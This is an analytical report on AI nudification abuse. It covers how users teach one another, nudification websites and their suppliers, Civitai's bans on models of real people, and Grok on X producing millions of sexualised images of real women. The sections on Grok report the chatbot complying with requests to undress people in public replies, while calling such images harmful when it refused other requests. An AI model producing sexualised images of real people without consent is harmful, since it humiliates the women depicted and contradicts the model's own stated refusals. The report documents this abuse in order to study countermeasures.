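Interfaces may rank below adapters and models partly because a user needs only one interface but may want a different adapter for every target. The software behind these counts searched for known names and phrases, so it missed posts that referred to a resource indirectly.

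In 75% of resource requests, users asked for what Medeiros's team calls tools for independent generation (adapters, models, prompts and interfaces). Ghosh and colleagues found a similar preference on Civitai's paid-request board, where tools for steering AI models dominated the requests. Users who ask for an adapter evidently expect to make more than one picture.

The 75% figure covers only one thread for enthusiasts, though, and people who want a quick result from a website have little reason to go there. The thread's users mentioned one checkpoint 1,049 times, more than any other, but it came up only 18 times in the Reddit forums, where much of the relevant activity promoted commercial apps. The term "independent" is also loose, because the chatbot Grok, which runs on its owner's servers, accounted for 1,295 of the 10,009 mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion.

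### How people learn

People learn to make AI images from one another, even when the images are lawful. *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography* analyzed 390 Reddit posts from August 2024 and found that 59.5% discussed how to produce AI-generated pornography, while 12.8% discussed the experience of using it. A moderator told Mink and colleagues that newcomers to a large community for AI sexual content ranged from experienced users looking for company to complete beginners who wanted to learn.

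Only three of Mink's 28 interviewees had any formal education in AI, though 11 had written code before. One learned some programming in the process. Another, who wanted to train a model on a character, joined many online groups for help and found the most skilled people in the sexual ones. Some members sell guides, but much of the help is free, and people give it for friendship, status or the pleasure of solving a problem.

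Groups devoted to abuse have long worked similarly. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research on the original Reddit deepfake forum and MrDeepFakes, which both combined technical discussion with community life. Beginners on such a forum get technical help from people who treat the abuse as a normal hobby.

In the 4chan thread, Medeiros and colleagues labelled 3,659 posts (1.3%) as the work of "educators", who share resources, answer technical questions and troubleshoot problems. About two-thirds of the posts that shared a resource drew at least one response, compared with 42% of the posts that asked for an image. The thread's guides also linked to 156 adapters, which depicted 141 famous women and no men. One poster asked how to target people he knew and was told that the same guide would work for them as well as for celebrities.

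### Do teachers create new producers?

Medeiros's team tried to measure the effect of this teaching by following the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of them had first appeared in another role, usually as participants in the conversation. Forty of the 71 (56%) had dealt with an educator before posting their first image. The researchers conclude that educators help turn bystanders into producers, and they suggest that restricting the exchange of resources may deter abuse better than targeting images alone.

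To show that teaching causes the change, one would need to know how often it happens without a teacher. The obvious comparison is with the 219 named users who never posted an image, but the paper does not report how many of them had dealt with an educator. The 56% would be striking if only a tenth of them had, but would mean very little if half had.

Even a large difference could have other explanations. People who have already decided to make images are the most likely to ask for help. The paper's main example is a user who asked for guidance on training an adapter, received three replies and later posted a first image. The replies probably saved that person time, but the user already wanted to learn. Users who spend months in a thread also have more chances to meet a teacher and to post an image, even if one doesn't lead to the other.

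The 71 named users are not a random sample of everyone who learned in the thread, because more than 95% of posts are anonymous and the few people who choose a name may be more committed than the rest. Even if the sample were random, it is small enough that the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 45% and 68%. A user may also have posted images anonymously before adopting a name, in which case the image counted as their first was a later one.

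Other errors could make the 56% too low. Many people probably learn by reading a guide or an old exchange without replying to anyone, and the study would count them as untaught. Medeiros and colleagues also suggest that the figure may be too low because their data miss everyone who was already making images before June 2025. That would lower the number of learners but not necessarily the percentage, since those people are missing from both the 40 and the 71.

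Teachers very likely make learning faster, and they probably enable some people who would otherwise have given up. The study cannot show how many.

### Asking for a picture or learning to make one

Only 0.4% of requests for images succeeded, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest on this basis that users who cannot get a picture from others may learn to make their own or turn to a commercial app. Of all 26,523 requests in the thread, 983 (3.7%) received a file or resource in reply, which implies that about one in ten requests for something other than an image succeeded.

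Cui and colleagues found that 22.6% of requests on another 4chan board got a response, partly because they matched faces across a whole thread instead of requiring a direct reply. Their method apparently accepts pictures posted before the request, so it could count a celebrity's picture that nobody had made for the requester. The paper that reports the 0.4% rate also describes most months as having three successes among 100 to 200 requests, which fits neither that rate nor the total of 17,702 requests.

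The boards also work differently. In the thread that Medeiros followed, users shared generated content in 111,470 posts, mostly without a request. On Cui's board, providers open threads to take requests, sometimes with a menu of effects. Active providers started the five busiest of these threads, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider, who posted 780 nudified items in 41 days, opened a new one.

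Users of the board Cui's team studied can therefore rely on a provider without learning to make the images themselves. Detailed tutorials were rare, and the team found links to only two complete guides. Still, 17 of the 61 active providers gave practical advice on matters such as hardware, prompts and adapter training. Stopping this instruction might eventually reduce the number of providers, but in the short term it would not help the people whose photographs have already been submitted.

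### Ways to slow the spread of skill

Guides are an attractive place to intervene because there are few of them and many people use each one. Users of the thread that Medeiros studied repost the same links whenever they start a new thread, so a forum could block known links automatically, and the sites that host the guides could delete them. Cui and colleagues want moderators to act on guides and links to models as well as on images. Many of the guides that Medeiros's team examined were no longer available when the team submitted its paper. Their disappearance may have had little effect, since the educator in the paper's example had saved a copy of a missing guide and passed it on.

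Deciding which guides to remove is also hard. One of the two that Cui's team found was about nudification and told readers where to find adapters of particular celebrities. The other was a general tutorial for a video model, and much of it explained how to cut the time needed to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five. Removing the second would hurt animators and students, and its advice would still be available in many other places. A workable rule would remove guides that discuss undressing real people or link to sexual adapters of them, and leave general instruction alone. Guide writers could respond by cutting those parts, but their guides would then be less convenient for abusers.

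The ten named users who attracted the most engagement in Medeiros's thread wrote only 290 educator posts, about 8% of the total, so action against them would reach little of the teaching. Anonymous users wrote 90%. The researchers say that educators are identifiable at scale, but their software identifies teaching posts and cannot link those written by the same person. 4chan records IP addresses, so its moderators, or police with a court order, could link some of the posts. Users of the thread complained, however, that moderators ignored rule-breaking and banned people who reported it.

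Police may already have grounds to investigate some of these people. All ten of the most influential named users had posted material that the researchers' software flagged as involving a minor, and the team reported the thread to the American clearing house for child-abuse reports. The software read only text, and most of the flagged posts concerned adult celebrities shown as children or people close to the age of 18, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. Other teachers may have broken no law by explaining how software works. Pressure on them may also move the teaching into encrypted groups, where fewer beginners will find it but outsiders will see less of it.

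Deterrence depends on users believing that the rules apply to them. Users in the 4chan thread knew about the Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025 against publishing NCII, but often dismissed it, partly because it does not cover people who only request images or teach. They were probably right that their own risk was low. Other offenders may not think about the law at all. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports on research by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues into how often people make, share or threaten to share such images. A warning that this is sexual abuse might make someone who sees it as a prank hesitate, but it is unlikely to surprise regular users of a forum devoted to it.

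Communities with mostly lawful members may be more promising. After an interview with Mink's team, one moderator considerably expanded the community's rules against non-consensual content. One of the interviewees who had admitted making NCII withdrew the admission when first asked about limits. These are two anecdotes, and the second may show only that the person had learned to be more careful. Still, beginners are more likely to listen to the people teaching them than to a regulator, and a moderator can refuse to help anyone who asks how to use a photograph of an acquaintance.

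Developers of local interfaces could turn a safety filter on by default and let users switch it off. This would take little effort, and it would spare people who do not want sexual pictures from seeing them by accident. It would probably stop few abusers, because anyone can change open-source software and beginners can learn from a guide which setting to change. The filter would also block life drawing and other lawful nudity, so many people with no bad intentions would learn to turn it off. A stricter design, in which the software reported suspicious pictures to its developer, would take away the privacy that leads many lawful users to work locally.

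Projects made for abuse are easier to act against than general-purpose interfaces. Wang and colleagues recommend that software projects check models before including them. GitHub could also remove projects designed for harmful services without affecting ordinary interfaces. Wang's team found 15 such projects, but they would be an imperfect list for this purpose because they include tools for sexual chat and for running fake social media accounts, which may have nothing to do with nudification.

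## Hosted nudification services and general-purpose chatbots

Many people who want a nudified picture don't want to install an image model or read a guide. Hosted services run the model for them. The customer uploads a photograph, picks an option from a menu, usually pays, and receives the picture within minutes.

Customers of a hosted nudification service control only the photograph and the menu choice. The operator chooses the base model and any adapters, turns the menu choice into a prompt and settings, and runs the model on computers that are often rented. Because every photograph and result passes through those computers, the operator could refuse a picture of a child, ask for proof that the person in the photograph agreed, or check the result before releasing it.

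A general-purpose chatbot that edits photographs can also produce nudified images if its safeguards fail. But its owner has a large lawful business to protect, while the operator of a nudification site has little reason to turn customers away.

### What the services sell

Nineteen of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues examined in July 2024 specialised in undressing women. Seventeen showed women in some state of undress on the landing page, and the text on 14 mentioned only women or girls. Eighteen offered automatic undressing. Of the remaining two, one swapped faces and the other charged $20 or more for a person to edit the photograph with AI tools. Nine sites also offered to put the person in a sexual scene, and five offered to change her clothes, for instance to lingerie.

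The team looked for any sign that the sites cared whether the person had agreed:

| Safeguard | Sites out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Asks users to confirm that they are 18 or over | 14 |
| Says somewhere that the user needs the person's consent | 10 |
| Mentions consent before the user generates a picture | 7 |
| Says in its terms that the person shown must be an adult | 7 |
| Verifies the person's consent or age | 0 |

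Nudification sites could properly verify the people in uploaded photographs. Gibson and colleagues point out that the sex-work industry already uses forms that record two identity documents for each performer, that Pornhub reviews every upload by hand, and that OnlyFans regularly checks the faces in uploads against verified identities. But a nudification site that did the same would hold identity papers alongside intimate images, and a leak would be disastrous for the people in them. The site would probably also lose most of its customers, judging by the advertising ISD found, in which sites promised to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends".

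Age checks on customers were no stricter in 2026. ISD found 181 websites that let users upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexual image or video, and could reach 163 of them from the United Kingdom. Of those 163, two checked that visitors were adults, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were, and 100 did neither.

Fourteen of the 20 sites in the Gibson sample had free features, and eight would nudify a picture for free but blurred or watermarked the result. At the cheapest paid level, an image cost between 6 cents and a dollar, with an average of 31 cents. The team's essay for USENIX, a computing association, gives an average of 64 cents, about twice as high as any average for automatic undressing in the paper itself. The 31-cent figure is safer to use because the paper includes the method behind it. By 2026, according to ISD, a picture cost between about 10 cents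 and a dollar, so prices seem to have changed little.

Two of the sites also charged customers for the ability to delete their history of generated pictures, which was sold as privacy for the customer, not for the people pictured. Only one of the 17 sites where visitors could open an account let them close it.

*New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes a second study, in which Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, narrowed an initial list of 101 to 29 apps. All 29 could make sexual images of women, and 12 could make them of men. The others gave men female bodies. Twenty-six had a free trial or a free tier.

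Williams excluded apps that set no minimum age for users or for the people shown, partly for legal reasons, so the 29 apps in the sample were probably more careful than the market as a whole. Almost half offered a way to have images taken down, and some said explicitly that this covered images made without consent. Services would have little need for this if customers followed the rules, and it helps a woman only if she knows which of the many services made the image.

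### Visitors and revenue

The 181 sites on ISD's list had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest had more than 9 million. ISD took its traffic data from SimilarWeb, which estimates website traffic. Someone who visits three of the sites presumably counts as three visitors in the total.

The list also includes face-swapping, photo-editing and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards against sexual use, and some of their visitors must have had non-sexual purposes, such as trying on clothes. The period covers the weeks when Grok was in the news, which may have led curious people to look for similar tools. The number of people who nudified somebody could be far below 40 million a month, though sites that ISD missed and bots on messaging apps would add to it.

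Earlier estimates do not establish a trend. The social network analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to only 34 providers in one month of 2023. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*, citing Indicator's audit of 85 sites, gives 18.5 million visitors in six months and annual revenue of about $36 million. Those figures imply that the average visitor spent almost a dollar, which seems high for sites where most people presumably try the free version and leave. A monthly figure of 18.5 million would put the average at about 16 cents, which is easier to believe, and would be closer to the other visitor counts.

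Outsiders cannot see the operators' accounts, so revenue estimates depend on guesses about how many visitors pay and how much. One site's advertising provides a partial check. According to ISD, the site's operator claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to people who brought in customers, at up to 40% of what those customers spent. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million on the site, but operators who want to recruit promoters have a reason to exaggerate.

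The number of websites also overstates the number of businesses. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator, because they had the same icon. Some operators run separate sites for different sexual tastes or languages, and a second site provides income if the first disappears. The sites' owners are hard to find. Four-fifths of the 181 domains hid the registrant's name, and the 14 companies that ISD could identify were registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in both England and Belize, and terms of service under Estonian law.

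### Customers as recruiters

Nudification services have trouble buying advertisements openly because the large platforms forbid such ads, so many reward their own customers for promoting the service. Five of the 20 sites in the Gibson study gave any user two or three free images for each new account opened through that user's link. Eight had a separate scheme that gave selected partners a share of the new customers' spending. The six that stated the share offered between 25% and 50%. About two-thirds of the 29 apps in the Williams study rewarded users for recruiting others.

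These rewards account for much of the talk about such apps on Reddit. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification app, of which 2,456 (66.7%) carried a referral link and only one mentioned consent. The team compiled its list of 54 apps from posts that contained links, so it may have missed apps that people discuss without promoting. The true share with referral links could therefore be lower.

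Many users promoted the apps, but most did so rarely. Of 1,543 users who mentioned an app, 1,021 shared referral links, an average of 2.4 times each. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore remove little of the promotion. None of the ten most prolific promoters had been banned from the forums where they posted. Promoters also advertised to each other, and almost half of the replies to the ten most-discussed referral posts contained links to apps.

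A change to one app's terms of service showed how much the promotion depends on the reward. The app had more mentions than any other until October 2025, when its owner changed the terms to let the company end the reward scheme and take credits away from users. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones came from people complaining about losing their credits. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that providers can act to reduce the spread of these apps.

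That is probably right, but the evidence comes from only one app, and nobody knows what else changed that month. Fewer mentions also may not mean fewer customers. More than a quarter of the promoters had shared links to several apps, so they could easily move to one that still paid. To get the same effect, an outsider would have to stop the rewards on many services at once, or persuade forums to block referral links to all of them.

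Promotion looked less like the work of ordinary customers on X than on TikTok. Between November 2025 and April 2026, ISD found more than 7,000 X posts linking to a single tool. They came from 3,674 accounts, many of which posted identical text at the same time. Some posts appeared under pictures of women in swimwear or of a girl who was visibly a minor. On TikTok, apparently genuine users said they would receive free credits for each video they made about a tool.

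### Models rented by the request

A nudification site does not need its own model. Five of the 20 sites in the Gibson study sold access to theirs through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send in a photograph and receive the result. Prices ran from $20 to $299 a month, and the most expensive subscription openly allowed resale and included a marketing plan. A newcomer could therefore open a site with a new name and design and leave all the image generation to an existing operator. Closing that operator's service might disable several such sites at once, but the service would keep running if only one of them were closed.

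Mainstream companies also rent out models that strangers have uploaded to the web. Wang and colleagues searched the catalogues of two companies that run image models for paying customers, and found 3,930 entries that matched models in their collection of 23,947 models for prohibited or restricted uses. One company listed 3,928 of them. The entries fell into overlapping groups, of which the largest, with 2,738 entries, was for sexualised poses, camera angles or props. There were 1,775 entries that copied protected characters or designs, and 1,263 for explicit sexual content.

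People who rent these models get the convenience of a hosted service and much of the choice that local users have. But the count needs careful reading, because most of the models in Wang's collection depict no real person, and sexual images of invented adults are often lawful. The companies do not publish how often customers use each model. A listing also does not show what a customer would receive, since a company can filter prompts and finished pictures on its own servers.

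Besides such filters, Wang and colleagues want companies to check models before offering them and to record where each came from. The checks would be easy to start, because 97% of the entries came from two sources and most of the models are labeled with their purpose. A company that offers thousands of community models cannot inspect each one by hand, but it can search the titles for the words Wang's team used.

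### Grok on X

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and xAI is owned by Elon Musk. Since December 2024, Grok has been part of X, Musk's social network. Users can tag Grok in a public reply, and its answer appears in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature for altering photographs of real people. According to The Independent, users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them in sexual positions.

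*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes how Grok removed the need to find a separate tool, save a photograph and look for somewhere to post the result. Users replied publicly to a photograph already on X with a request, and the finished image also appeared as a public reply, so the woman and her followers could watch it happen. ISD found threads in which users made increasingly degrading demands under a woman's picture.

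ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted in the two weeks up to 11 January. Not all the requests were sexual in the ordinary sense; for example, one asked for a niqab.

### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it labelled 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised, a count given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled up:

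$$4.62\text{ million} \times \frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \approx 3.00\text{ million}$$

The random sample is large enough that chance alone would move the estimated total by only about 30,000 in either direction. Labelling errors matter much more. If one in ten of the images labelled as sexualised was not, the estimate would drop by 300,000.

The more important limit is that the CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Its estimate of 3 million sexualised images can therefore include images of invented people and of users who edited pictures of themselves. The number of nudified people must be lower, partly because many users asked for several versions of the same picture.

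The New York Times (2026) made its own, more conservative estimate, which counted only images of women. It found that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Decoder gives the period as nine days. The two estimates do not conflict, because they counted different things over different periods. Even the lower one is far above the 24,105 nudified items that Cui and colleagues found on a 4chan board over six weeks.

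The CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less certain. The published total implies that the sample contained about 101 such images. With so few, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a generated image adds more doubt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the figure is a middle estimate, not a minimum, and a court might not class every sexualised image of a child as CSAM. Even if the estimate were several times too high, the true number would still be extraordinary for 11 days.

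### What xAI and the regulators did

X first blamed users, and its safety account said at the start of January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it added technical limits meant to stop Grok from undressing real people. Engadget cited reports that the separate Grok app could still do so after the second change.

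A paywall reduces casual abuse and leaves a payment record that police could use, but it also turns the abuse into a paid service. An independent audit of 43 incidents, cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, argued that the paywall made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

ISD says that Grok appears to have stopped producing the images, although users were still posting 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March. The study of X shows that Grok was still producing some of them. The study used about 2 million public conversations with Grok, collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026, all after the restrictions. Of these, 50,041 in which Grok had made an image could be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of them (3.05% of the 50,041) a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and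 Grok had complied. In 57 cases the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and without those the share is 2.94%.

The 65% and 3% figures for Grok's images measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much abuse changed. The CCDH counted any sexualised image, while the later study counted only cases in which a user requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The later study also has no data from before the restrictions, so it cannot show how well they worked. The fall in requests that ISD measured suggests that the volume dropped a great deal, though the news coverage had also died down by then.

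The 3% figure is reasonably reliable for what it covers. The team could not retrieve the pictures in another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for being abusive. Even if X removed all of them for that reason, the share would stay below 6%. The classification is less reliable, because one person made the final decisions to spare colleagues from seeing the material, and annotators did not always agree on what counted as intimate in a test of 200 conversations.

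A small group made many of the requests. Of the 839 users involved, the 170 with more than one confirmed case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Unlike the scattered promoters on Reddit, these users would be worth banning, and X could find them easily because they made their requests in public and X's rules required them to use paid accounts.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The study's software classed 23% as private individuals, but it was right only about half the time, so that figure is very unreliable.

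The requests also show why the new limits failed to catch everything. Users most often asked for a more revealing picture (60% of requests) or a sexualised outfit (54%), while 42% of requests were for removing clothing or adding nudity. Users often sexualised a picture through a series of small edits, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that checks each request for forbidden words will miss many of these edits. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* recommends that platforms examine the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the finished image, before anything appears in public. This would sometimes block harmless edits, such as a swimwear brand's own advertisement or a joke costume, but that seems a minor drawback given that the tool publishes its results under other people's photographs.

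By 22 January, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun to investigate whether the images broke their laws, according to The New York Times. Britain's investigator was Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates.

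The investigations have moved much more slowly than the abuse. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October. In December, in the week that an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more AI rules or only had to enforce its existing ones. The Grok case gives some support to the second view. X introduced both of its restrictions within 17 days of launching the feature, under public pressure and long before any regulator had finished its work. But the images had already been published, and in late March ISD could still find sexualised images on X that Grok had made in December.

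### Other chatbots

Other mainstream chatbots besides Grok could also sexualise photographs. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation which found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to change women's clothing in photographs to bikinis. The investigation shows that the chatbots' safeguards can fail, but it does not show how often they do.

ISD asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek) for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused. Such refusals predict little about what a chatbot's image tool will do. Grok described nudified images as unethical and seriously harmful to victims when it refused, yet it had been making them on request.

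A fair comparison would ask every chatbot to make the same series of edits to the same photographs, used with their subjects' consent. Without such a test, nobody can confidently rank the companies' safeguards. Researchers also cannot study ChatGPT or Gemini as they studied Grok, because most conversations with those chatbots are private. The lack of a comparable scandal is some evidence that their safeguards work better than Grok's, but abuse in private chats could continue for a long time before anyone outside the company noticed.

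The clearest difference between Grok and private chatbots is that Grok posted its pictures publicly, under the victim's own photograph. A person who gets a bikini picture from a private chatbot still has to post it somewhere. Private chatbots may therefore cause less public humiliation, even if their filters are no stricter. Ding and colleagues report that advocates expect more abuse as companies add "spicy" and "erotica" modes. These modes could be safe if they refused every photograph of a real person, but they would then also refuse adults who want sexual pictures of themselves.

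### The companies that services depend on

Nudification services depend on other companies to stay online, take payments and attract customers. Most of these suppliers are ordinary businesses, and ISD stresses that many may not know what their customers sell.

| Supplier | How much the services use it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and hosting | Cloudflare served 104 of 181 sites, and Vercel 28 | ISD |
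| Web addresses | Namecheap had registered 65 of 181 | ISD |
| Sign-in | 12 of 20 sites accepted a Google account, 4 Discord and 3 Apple | Gibson and colleagues |
| Payment | 17 of 20 took cryptocurrency, 8 PayPal and 7 credit cards | Gibson and colleagues |
| Search engines | 25% of visits to the ten busiest sites | ISD |
| Social media | 3.6% of those visits | ISD |
| Display advertising | 2.7% of those visits | ISD |

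#### Web hosting

Losing a supplier can shut a site down. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that data had been lost. But MrDeepFakes had a community and an archive that nobody could quickly rebuild. A nudification site has little to lose except its name, and the software that most of these sites use makes it easy to change hosts. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that new versions soon replace the tools that companies remove, and often use the old names to attract users. ISD therefore thinks that hosts and registrars would have to act together. If Cloudflare alone dropped its 104 sites, many would probably be back within days.

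#### Payment firms

Payment companies have broken up an illegal trade before. Gibson and colleagues recall that researchers once traced a spam network's income to three banks, and that the network stopped once it could no longer collect payments. American state attorneys general have written to payment companies about nudification, hoping for a similar result.

Operators have prepared for pressure on card companies. Five of the 20 sites in the Gibson study accepted only cryptocurrency, and four gave discounts of 10% to 20% for using it. ISD followed the payment pages of 28 sites and found that card-payment buttons often led to a purchase of cryptocurrency, so the card company might not see what the customer was really buying. Some sites and most of the bots on the messaging app Telegram also accept Telegram's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Pressure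 on card companies would still do some good, because each extra step loses customers. A teenager with a debit card may give up when asked to buy cryptocurrency, though no published figures show how many do.

#### Sign-in systems

A sign-in button lets a customer open an account in seconds and makes an unknown site look trustworthy. In August 2024, after WIRED asked about such buttons on 16 undressing websites, Discord and Apple said they had removed the developer accounts behind them. Removing these accounts takes a sign-in provider almost no effort and harms no lawful user. But it is a weak obstacle, because a site can ask for an email address instead, and four of the 20 sites in the Gibson study let visitors start generating images without any account.

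#### App stores

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, so they have more control than most suppliers. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though many customers may have used them for other editing. The stores then removed most of the apps. ISD still found others in March using common search terms, but in June the same terms returned none.

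This is one of the clearer successes, at least for apps that advertise what they do. Such a search would miss a photo editor that can undress people but never mentions it. To find those apps, the stores would have to repeatedly test what each app does with a photograph, because the developer can change the model on its servers without changing the app.

#### Advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising nudification apps on its platforms. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its ad review. The effect on other advertisers seems to have been small. ISD found that pages had posted one ad for a nudification tool more than 600 times between April and July 2025, and some such ads ran for months.

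Advertising brought 4.39 million visits to the ten busiest sites in three months, or 2.7% of the total. Its real contribution may be larger, because someone who discovers a site through an advertisement can type the address next time, and SimilarWeb will count that as a direct visit. Direct visits made up just over half of the traffic. Social media's contribution may be undercounted in the same way. YouTube sent more visitors than any other social media platform (1.82 million), largely from videos that its own rules seem to forbid.

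#### Search engines

Search engines reach people who have already decided to look for a tool. The attorneys general also wrote to search companies, but in 2026 a simple query still produced links to nudification apps on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo. Many of the results were articles ranking the "best" apps, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Search companies could rank these articles lower without affecting news reports or advice for victims. A quarter of visits to the busiest sites came from unpaid search results, so ranking the articles lower would probably achieve more than ending display advertising entirely.

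#### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited nudification websites, relying partly on California's law against unfair business practices. Chiu's office said that by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and that one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites.

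That is a good result for a city government, but its effect on the market is harder to see. The 16 sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the ten busiest sites on ISD's list received 161 million, or about 54 million a month. The lists are different, and the later one includes some general editing tools, so the increase may not be real, but customers evidently had no trouble finding other sites.

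## Sharing and removing models and adapters

A court can order a nudification website to close, but an adapter is a small file that thousands of people may already have downloaded. When a model-hosting platform deletes an adapter, it removes the listing, the search result and the easiest way to get the file. Copies remain on users' computers, and any of those users can publish the adapter again elsewhere.

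### How the files travel

Makers usually publish an adapter first on a large platform, with a title, a description and sample pictures. Other platforms sometimes copy the listing, and sometimes the file too, to enlarge their own collections. Makers also spread their work themselves. Of the 23,947 models for prohibited or restricted uses that Wang and colleagues collected, 2,093 had links to the same model on another platform.

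Archives exist to keep models available after a platform has deleted them. One archive in Wang's study publishes no content rules or complaints procedure. It is mainly an index that describes models and links to files hosted by other companies, including Hugging Face. Those companies can delete the files even if the archive's operators ignore complaints.

Other files never appear on public platforms, or are moved from them to less visible places. In the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues followed, 4,014 posts mentioned file-sharing services and 1,730 mentioned model-hosting platforms. Users exchange adapters, checkpoints and collections of photographs through file-sharing services, often through short-lived links.

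Private groups are even harder for outsiders to find. Long-standing users wrote 8% of the thread's posts, but 20% of those that mentioned Telegram and 34% of those that mentioned a more secretive messaging app. Newcomers without contacts in these groups depend more on public listings, so removing a listing could reduce abuse even if copies survive elsewhere.

### Civitai's rules before 2025

Civitai's old rules banned showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", and people could ask the site to remove models of themselves. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, the rules covered the pictures on the site, not what a model could produce. An uploader could publish an adapter of an actress without her consent as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed.

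Wagner and Cetinić describe the same blind spot. They counted 33,804 adapters tagged as imitating a real person, which made up 15.27% of the models and adapters in their dataset.

Civitai also helped people commission such models through Bounties, its paid-request feature. Many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, by the technology news site 404 Media, found at least one request for a private person with no significant public presence online.

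After a separate investigation by 404 Media, Civitai stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined a real celebrity's name with sexual terms. The filter protected only people whose names it recognised, and it didn't apply to images made outside Civitai's servers with downloaded adapters.

### The changes of April and May 2025

On 23 April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them.

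The loss of income probably did little to deter model makers. By the end of 2024, the 34,439 "Celebrity" models in Hawkins's study had received about $1,500 in tips, or around four cents per model. Some makers earned more from paid requests or from other websites. Wang's team found 1,393 links from model listings to outside pages, and 43% of these led to sites that sell memberships, files or services.

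A month later Civitai banned the models altogether. Its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, covered any depiction of a real person, celebrity or private individual, however innocent the picture. Uploaders could still retrieve their own files for a short time. Civitai said it had to finish the removal that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The site later deleted at least 50,000 models.

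Payment companies got Civitai to ban models of real people within weeks, after years of reporting on the abuse had failed to do so, presumably because the site could not run for long without a way to take money. But they are a crude regulator, since they negotiated in private and their demands covered fictional fetishes that harm nobody as well as models of real people. Civitai's ban also removed models suited to political satire, including two of Vladimir Putin.

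From 31 July 2025, the model developer Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its image generator. Licence terms may do little to restrain someone running a model at home, but a company that runs the model for customers has more to lose by ignoring them.

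Civitai has kept its restriction on real people, according to a comparison of platform rules by Wang's team, whose data run to May 2026. The same study found 10,678 models for prohibited or restricted uses on the site, more than on any other platform. That count does not mean that the ban failed, because it includes any use that at least one of seven platforms restricts. The largest group, models for sexualised poses and camera angles, breaks the rules of only three platforms, and Civitai is not among them.

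### Hugging Face's rules and enforcement

Hugging Face is a much broader platform. It had more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues examined it, and a little over 50,000 of them generated images from text. The company described its approach to moderating uploads in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023).

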